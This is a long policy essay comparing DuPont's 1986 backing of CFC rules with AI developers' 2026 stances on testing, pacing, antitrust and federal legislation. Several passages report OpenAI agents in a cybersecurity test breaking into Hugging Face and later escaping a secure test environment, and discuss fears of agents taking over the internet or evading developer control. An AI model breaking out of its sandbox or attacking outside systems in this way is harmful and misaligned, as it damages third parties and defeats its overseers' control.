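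- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training it.
- The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those risks.
- The government could block or deter a model's deployment if it found an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Safeguards would protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
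- The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft, test their own defences and report safety incidents promptly.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. But a regulator can check how much compute was used before anyone has tested the model. Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems might eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

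OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models, but the blueprint ruled out giving it the power "to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). That week, Altman also urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

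Mandatory testing has some value even if the developer alone decides whether to release the model, because a bad result would embarrass the developer and help anyone who later sued it. But it is a weaker rule than the one Altman proposed in 2023, a licence that the government could take away.

OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the route to such a framework "reverse federalism," in which states adopt similar laws that then become the basis of a national standard.

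### OpenAI moves towards mandatory rules

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to warn any organisation whose security their models had breached (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to pass legislation before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills. Two dealt with the outside organisations that would assess or audit AI systems. A third would protect young people who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would make companies that sell synthetic genes follow federal screening standards.

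The four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to win votes there, though it may have made Newsom more willing to sign. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The break-in had also made strict regulation more likely, which would have been a reason to reconsider even without the jump.

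Six days later Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to submit their models to independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. This partial support is the clearest example of OpenAI backing a specific, enforceable federal rule.

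### The September call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not treat this one as OpenAI's failure alone.

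By "pacing" he meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, rather than halting training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

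Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law required it. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. He accepted that this last part might fail, and said that democracies could safely slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

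Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings. Without evaluators inside a company, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down.

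The heads of three rival developers responded within nine hours, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records what they wrote. Musk posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment by giving evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific in those posts.

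Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz suggested another motive for the companies' sudden agreement: putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

### The antitrust problem

AI developers that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including some agreements between competitors to limit output. Lawfare points out that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Those rules would also make the pause look more like an illegal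 agreement about when to release products.

Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter developers even from clearly helpful cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without requiring officials to take part. He did not ask the EU for one, and Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports Altman's view that "pacing is not stopping". Altman thought OpenAI could start without a waiver or a new law.

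Within a week, on 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. Huamani (2026) summarises their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

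The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Three executives' praise for a rival's essay seems unlikely to amount to an agreement to restrain trade. A detailed private deal would be much riskier. If Congress set the pace by law, each company would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with its rivals.

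OpenAI did hold back on its own that month. On 26 September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

### The White House

President Donald Trump quickly pushed back, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. He softened his tone in early November, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

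The White House took up part of Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomes a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

On the night the September essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates.

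### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been asking for in private. The company had shown the draft to a few congressional offices, and it was considerably weaker than the June proposal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

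The word "imminent" could matter as much as the size of the harm. A model might be able to help design a biological weapon even though nobody is known to have tried to use it for that. Its developer could then argue that the danger is real but not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found other weaknesses in the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but was not told to consider the harm from leaving it on the market. The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 without giving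 the Commerce Department power to set safety standards in their place.

Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as company security and automated AI research. He attributed its weak enforcement to Anthropic's experience with an administration that had targeted it. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved, but a court hearing would also slow the government down when a model was in fact dangerous.

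Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see what the June ideas would look like as a bill. He wrote that the draft left out some things the company hoped to see in law because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and argues that it missed the point, since lawmakers would treat such a draft as what Anthropic was asking for. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

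### Amodei's November principles

Amodei's next essay, published on 30 November, was much more demanding than the draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he thought any federal law should contain:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
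- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before developers could use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
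- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power over training and internal use matters because a model that speeds up AI research or escapes its developer's control can be dangerous before anyone sells it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while taking a test.

The two companies' proposals have differed most over who could stop a model:

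| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | The developer; CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Anthropic's proposal, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government, for unacceptable risk in four areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal court, for imminent risk above set thresholds |
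| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or licensed private testers | The government, including during training and internal use |

Amodei also moved away from the draft's position on state law. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with both points.

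To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei proposed stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft.

He listed steps Anthropic had already taken. It now waited 14 days after training each model before letting the model do research on improving future ones. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

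The 14-day wait is short. It would take up about 15% of the cycle for a company that finished a new model every three months, and staff could keep using the previous model for research. The delay in training was probably a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic could abandon either step at any time, and Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

OpenAI's voluntary measures have the same limitation. In September, Lehane listed several, including monitoring everything the company's new Astra model did and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. He said OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, but OpenAI itself would decide when to do so.

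### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think the developers want regulation to keep competitors out. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it too expensive for anyone to use. It describes restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, as central to Amodei's plan. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

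The companies reply that the rules would apply only to the largest developers. Lehane wanted them to cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not startups or researchers far from the frontier, and warned against using safety law to restrict open models. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even though people accused it of regulatory capture.

A compute threshold would spare most startups. It would do less for companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since these companies would have to pay for tests, security and resident evaluators out of much smaller sales. Open models would also be harder to fit into a system of blocking and recall, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Regulators might therefore be stricter with open models from the start.

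When Hashim and Mowshowitz criticised the draft bill, they in effect accused Anthropic of seeking weak rules to protect itself, which is nearly the opposite of seeking demanding rules to burden its rivals. Amodei's essays could reflect a wish to burden rivals or a sincere belief that the risks are serious, but the draft bill fits self-protection better. Different people at Anthropic may have wanted different things, which is roughly how Amodei explained the discrepancy in December.

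### Pressure from courts, Brussels and Congress

Developers also have to consider what governments might do without their help. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The European Union already has the kind of powers that American lawmakers are still discussing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

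Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority.

Trump can still veto a bill, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

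## Which of the CFC conditions hold for AI developers

DuPont changed its position when circumstances favoured regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all favoured it. They expected climate change to be harder to address, because the costs of preventing it would be concentrated while the benefits would be widely dispersed. AI could also be harder to regulate, depending on which of DuPont's circumstances AI developers share.

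Proposals for governing AI often borrow from other fields. Amodei has drawn on aircraft certification and on the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draw on nuclear treaties and their inspectors. The comparison with CFCs below covers seven conditions and is an inference from the two histories, not a finding from any of these works.

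### A fallback worse than the rule

In 1986, DuPont's alternative to an international agreement was strict American rules that would not bind its European competitors. AI developers instead face a patchwork of laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and the EU can fine developers and restrict their models. The Democrats who take over Congress in January want a federal law, but Trump may well veto it.

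The American part of the patchwork costs the leading developers little. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market study by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, businesses were spending $177 billion a year on AI by September 2026, and the leading developers received 69% of it. Together they take in about $122 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every four minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a far more serious threat.

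The patchwork also favours foreign competitors less than the 1978 aerosol ban did. If a state or the EU sets conditions for selling a model, foreign developers who sell there have to meet them too. But a developer in China could ignore rules on training or internal use. Amodei now wants governments to have the power to set such rules, so the strictest American rules under discussion are also the most likely to favour foreign competitors, which was DuPont's complaint about the aerosol ban.

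AI developers are in a moderately similar position to DuPont's. They have good reason to expect more regulation, but no American court or agency has yet given them a deadline like the one the EPA faced in 1987.

### A compliant product to sell

When governments restricted CFCs, DuPont could hope to sell the same customers substitutes. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is a model that does the same work and passes the required tests. If the law kept untested models out of banks and hospitals, a developer with good security and a trained safety staff would have a compliant product when the law took effect. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Other companies could also sell testing as a service, but developers couldn't if the testers had to be independent.

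Pacing is harder to compare to the CFC case because it limits the product itself. A refrigerator maker that could not get enough CFC-12 would eventually buy HFC-134a, but a customer who wants a more capable model than the law currently allows can only wait or buy from a seller outside the law's reach.

Still, a slowdown that applied to everyone might not hurt profits much at first. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent on developing models this year is generating $1.70 of revenue. If all developers slowed together, their development costs would probably fall before their sales did, and profits could even rise, much as CFC quotas were likely to raise producers' profits. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

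Investors do not seem to have seen Anthropic's 14-day wait and the delay to the next model as a costly sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them. But these were small steps, and one morning's trading proves little.

The savings would last only while customers had no better alternative. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token, the unit of text a model processes, fell by 84% between early January and late November on its platform, which sells access to many companies' models. In a market like that, a company that stops improving its models soon has to cut its prices. The comparison with DuPont is therefore fair for rules on testing but weak for a limit on the pace of development.

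### Few producers and a pivotal leader

By one measure, AI is more concentrated than CFC production was. Many businesses buy access to models through an API, which lets their software call a model. Menlo Ventures estimates that 55% of this spending goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. DuPont made only 20 to 25% of the world's CFCs.

OpenAI leads by another measure. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for running AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Menlo has an obvious interest in a measure that puts Anthropic first, but the two surveys ask about different things, so both could be accurate.

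Market share also shifts faster among leading AI developers than it did among CFC makers. DuPont's share of the world CFC market was about the same in the mid-1980s as ten years earlier. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in one year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%.

The main competitors outside the American companies are Chinese developers of open models, also called open-weight models. How large they look depends on whether one counts use or money:

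| Measure | Open-weight models' share |
|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78%, up from 31% a year earlier |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Just over a quarter |
| Use by American businesses, September 2026 | 19% |
| Spending by American businesses on models | 4% |

Chinese models account for 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, according to the Chinese reporter 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. Open models make up 4% of American businesses' total spending on models, so Chinese open models make up about 3.6%.

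That is a small share, but how close these models are to the frontier matters more for a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes Kimi K3, released in July, as probably the most capable Chinese model. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap looks wider for some dangerous abilities. In cyberattack tests by the American and British governments, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

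A leading AI developer that held back alone would lose customers faster than DuPont would have. CFC makers had to ship a heavy, cheap chemical to any customer they won from a competitor, whereas OpenRouter's customers can use models from dozens of developers through one connection.

It is less clear that any AI developer is pivotal. Amodei believes that a leading company leads others to improve their safety practices, partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. This is his own account, and it concerns only voluntary practices. The record on legislation is mixed. Anthropic's cautious approval did not save SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. If Trump is going to veto any federal bill, a developer's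 support will matter only if it helps win the Republican votes needed to override him.

The AI industry is concentrated enough that a law on a handful of companies would cover most of the American market, much as it was for CFCs. However, the leading AI developer is less dominant than DuPont was among CFC producers.

### Binding foreign rivals

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not. The usual proposal for creating a similar incentive in AI is to control access to advanced chips. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022, and also controls exports of the equipment used to make them.

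Ansari points out that these controls depend on, but don't themselves provide, ways for officials to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips passing through third countries, and stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power from a cloud provider. Amodei wants to close some of these gaps. According to Stanton, he would also block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

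Even perfect chip controls would differ from the treaty's trade limits, which a country could escape by joining the treaty or following its rules. China faces the chip controls whether or not it regulates its own developers, so the controls may preserve the American lead but give China no reason to slow down. A closer copy of the treaty would offer chips in exchange for limits that outsiders could verify. Amodei instead wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls in place.

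Rich countries could also restrict access to their markets by forbidding companies to sell or host models that had not passed government tests. This would be more like the treaty's ban on imported products. It would cover a Chinese developer's paid service and any American cloud company that hosted its models, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

The lead that chip controls protect may also be too short for the pacing Amodei has in mind. Parekh, again citing Reuters, writes that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own 14. If every new generation of American models arrived two or three months late and Chinese developers kept to their schedule, a four-month lead would be gone by the second generation. This is close to a worst case, because a wait before using a model for research might delay the next model by less than the full wait,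 and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. But the example shows why Leavy (2026) objected to the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Incomplete coverage is also more dangerous for AI than it was for CFCs. A country that made 5% of the world's CFCs and stayed outside the treaty could undo only a small part of the benefit. In a passage quoted by Stanton, Amodei warned that a single careless AI company could endanger everyone, even if all the others were careful. The comparison with CFCs is weak on this condition, and that matters most for a speed limit.

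AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may still be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. The United States took this approach with CFC aerosols in 1978, and American producers complained about the result for years.

### The cost to users

CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers could tolerate expensive substitutes. Testing rules should be at least as easy for AI users to bear. Suppose, for illustration, that tests, security and resident evaluators together cost the leading developers a combined $1 billion a year. That would be less than 1% of the $122 billion they receive from businesses. A challenger with $1 billion in sales that had to spend a third as much would be spending a third of its revenue.

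A speed limit on AI development would leave existing software working, whereas a sudden CFC ban would have made existing refrigerators useless. Users would lose only future improvements, though these could be very valuable. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, in which case a year's delay would lead to many deaths. But nobody can know in advance who would die, so the people with the most to lose from a slowdown are unlikely to organise against it.

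Business customers can organise, but they can also switch to cheaper open models. 岳 gives average prices of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. That ratio of about five to one happens to match the low end of what DuPont expected its substitutes to cost relative to CFCs. DuPont could expect customers to pay such prices because governments were going to restrict CFCs. In AI, regulators would find the cheaper open models the hardest to restrict. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American bet on frontier models could already be losing ground to them.

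Many customers still pay for quality. Anthropic earned more from tokens in July than any competitor despite charging more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. That premium depends on clearly better models, and a speed limit that exempted open models would shrink it. Testing rules therefore closely resemble the CFC case on cost, but a speed limit does so only if users can't easily switch to models it doesn't cover.

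### A quantity that inspectors can count

Regulators could control CFCs by counting the tonnes produced. A few companies made them, nearly everything they made ended up in the air, and a tonne of CFC-12 did as much damage in 1998 as in 1986.

Training compute is the best available equivalent for AI. Ansari lists the reasons: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of calculations is a definite figure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is no longer a large amount. An American order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would pass the EU's threshold in

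10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

The harder problem is that training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every T years, a fixed limit of C calculations will after t years allow what would once have taken

C × 2^(t/T)

If T were one year, for example, a fixed limit would permit eight times as much after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This is sensible, but someone would still have to measure capability.

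CFCs were measured in tonnes, a unit no one had to argue about. A speed limit on AI development needs a similarly clear measure from the start. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities", and the AI Futures Project also defines pacing by capability level. Developers and regulators could argue for months about whether a model was significantly better than the last one.

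Checking the figures is difficult too. Ansari finds that the EU, British and American approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who are trying to hide something. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to 4 years of development and then another 4 years to spread widely. They might therefore be in general use in five and a half to eight years, whereas Amodei was worried in September about what could happen in 6 to 12 months.

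Governments also had poor CFC data in 1986, but they knew what they wanted to count, and the treaty still worked. The similarity to AI is moderate for compute and weak for capability.

### Evidence of harm

When DuPont changed its position, scientists had measured a large loss of ozone over Antarctica but did not know the cause. AI developers have nearly the opposite problem after the break-in at Hugging Face, because investigators have a fairly good idea of what the agents did but the damage was small. By Amodei's account, no one was hurt and the economic cost was minimal. People disagree about whether more capable agents would do something much worse.

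Much of the other evidence supports different rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, such as crashes of self-driving cars and biased hiring software. These incidents are good reasons for product safety law, but they are little help in deciding whether developers should wait three months between models.

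Ozone modellers could also estimate the effects of the options that governments faced. Their projections missed the ozone hole, but Steed and McFarland could still put DuPont's own sales growth into similar models and see the projected effect on ozone. No AI company can make a comparable projection of the harm from its next doubling of training compute.

The break-in strongly resembles the ozone hole as a political event, but only weakly as a measurement. Both were unexpected and easy to picture, and both alarmed people before experts agreed on what they meant. OpenAI's endorsements in August and September suggest that the break-in has had some of the same political effect.

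### Applying the model of support

In the model of DuPont's choice, a firm supports a rule if

(q₁ − q₀) × [G − (dD + (1 − d)N)] > c

For an AI developer, G is profit under the rule it might support, N is profit with no new rules, and D is profit under the stricter or more awkward rules that would otherwise arrive with probability d. The developer's support raises the chance of the rule by q₁ − q₀, and speaking up costs it c. Each condition changes one or more of these terms.

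| Condition | What it changes | Likeness to CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter or patchwork fallback | d and D | Moderate |
| Compliant product | G | Fair for testing, weak for a speed limit |
| Few producers, pivotal leader | q₁ − q₀ | Close on concentration, weak on a single leader |
| Means to bind foreign rivals | G | Weak |
| Low cost to users | G, and c if customers object | Close for testing, doubtful for a speed limit |
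| Countable quantity | G, because rivals may cheat | Moderate for compute, weak for capability |
| Evidence of harm | d and q₀ | Strong in politics, weak in measurement |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading developer would earn 100 with no new rules and 70 under a bad patchwork of rules, and that it thinks the patchwork has a 50% chance of arriving. Its fallback if a proposed rule fails is then an expected 85. Publicly supporting a rule raises that rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points and costs the developer 2.

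| Rule | G | Expected gain before the cost of speaking up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for every model sold in the country | 95 | 0.3 × (95 − 85) = 3 | Supports |
| Speed limit on domestic developers only | 75 | 0.3 × (75 − 85) = −3 | Opposes |
| Speed limit that also binds every serious rival | 105 | 0.3 × (105 − 85) = 6 | Supports |

The same company backs tests and fights a speed limit, with no change in its managers' beliefs or values. Tests cost it a little but spare it the patchwork, while a domestic speed limit sends customers to foreign competitors. Even if the patchwork were certain, the company would gain only 0.3 × (75 − 70) = 1.5 from backing the speed limit. That is too little to win its support, so it would stop opposing the limit and say nothing.

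The answer can change if managers also count the risk of a disaster. If a disaster would wipe out the company's profits and the domestic speed limit would prevent it, the company should support the limit once its managers put the chance of disaster without it at about 20% or more. Managers who also cared about harm to other people would support it at a lower probability.

Anthropic does not fit this example, because its chief executive has asked for a speed limit. He may think the risk of disaster is high, or expect export controls to hold back the Chinese developers. Speaking up may also have no downside for him. An essay in favour of safety may help with recruiting and reputation, which would make c negative, and a company with a negative c should speak up even when its support changes nothing. DuPont had to persuade hundreds of worried customers before it said anything, which is a reason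 to give AI executives' general statements less weight than DuPont's.

An expected veto has a similar effect. If support raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 0.05 instead of 0.3, the gain from backing tests falls to 0.5, and a company that would lose something by speaking up would stay silent. One that liked the publicity would still endorse the bill, knowing it probably wouldn't have to comply.

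### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The last row of the example, where the leader earns more under the rule than with no rule, has a well-known precedent. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of the country's cigarettes, had supported such a law for years. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

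Rivals argued that the law would preserve Philip Morris's lead. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed to win smokers away from Marlboro. It required companies to get the agency's permission to sell new products, but let products on sale by early 2007 stay on the market. It also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright. Reynolds and Lorillard soon sued over the marketing limits, but Philip Morris did not join them. Ten years later, Philip Morris still had about half of a shrinking market. This fits the rivals' argument but doesn't prove it, because the company might have kept its share without the law.

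Health groups wanted the law too, and a leader's self-interest does not make a rule bad. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances "the green and the greedy" and think governments should look for more of them. But Philip Morris gave up much less than DuPont. It could keep selling the same cigarettes, whereas the treaty DuPont accepted halved the output of its main CFCs and led to their phaseout.

A speed limit on AI could resemble either case. Developers take customers from each other by releasing new models, as Google found this year, so a rule that spaced out releases would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. OpenAI and Google could reasonably ask whether they would be accepting a safety measure or Anthropic's lead. The answer would depend partly on the details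 of the bill. A bill that exempted models already on sale, as the tobacco law exempted existing cigarettes, would favour the leader. A waiting period that began only when a model passed the previous best would hold back the leader more than the companies behind it.

### What would count as a DuPont-like act

A developer would be doing something comparable to what DuPont did if it backed a named bill with penalties that bound the developer itself. Several details would make such support more convincing:

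- The company endorses the text of a bill or treaty, not a set of principles, and does so while the vote is still in doubt.
- Someone outside the company can stop one of its models, or fine it enough to affect its decisions.
- The rule covers the company's existing models and its internal use of new ones, and requires more than it already does.
- It keeps its support when legislators make the bill stricter, and neither it nor its executives pay for campaigns against the sponsors.
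- It publishes information that makes regulation easier, such as how long a test takes or how much a delay would cost.

DuPont's September 1986 statement would fail much of this test. The company endorsed a treaty that no one had yet drafted, named no figure, and later resisted the cuts. The statement did well on the last item, because its five-year estimate for substitutes helped people who wanted far stricter rules than DuPont did.

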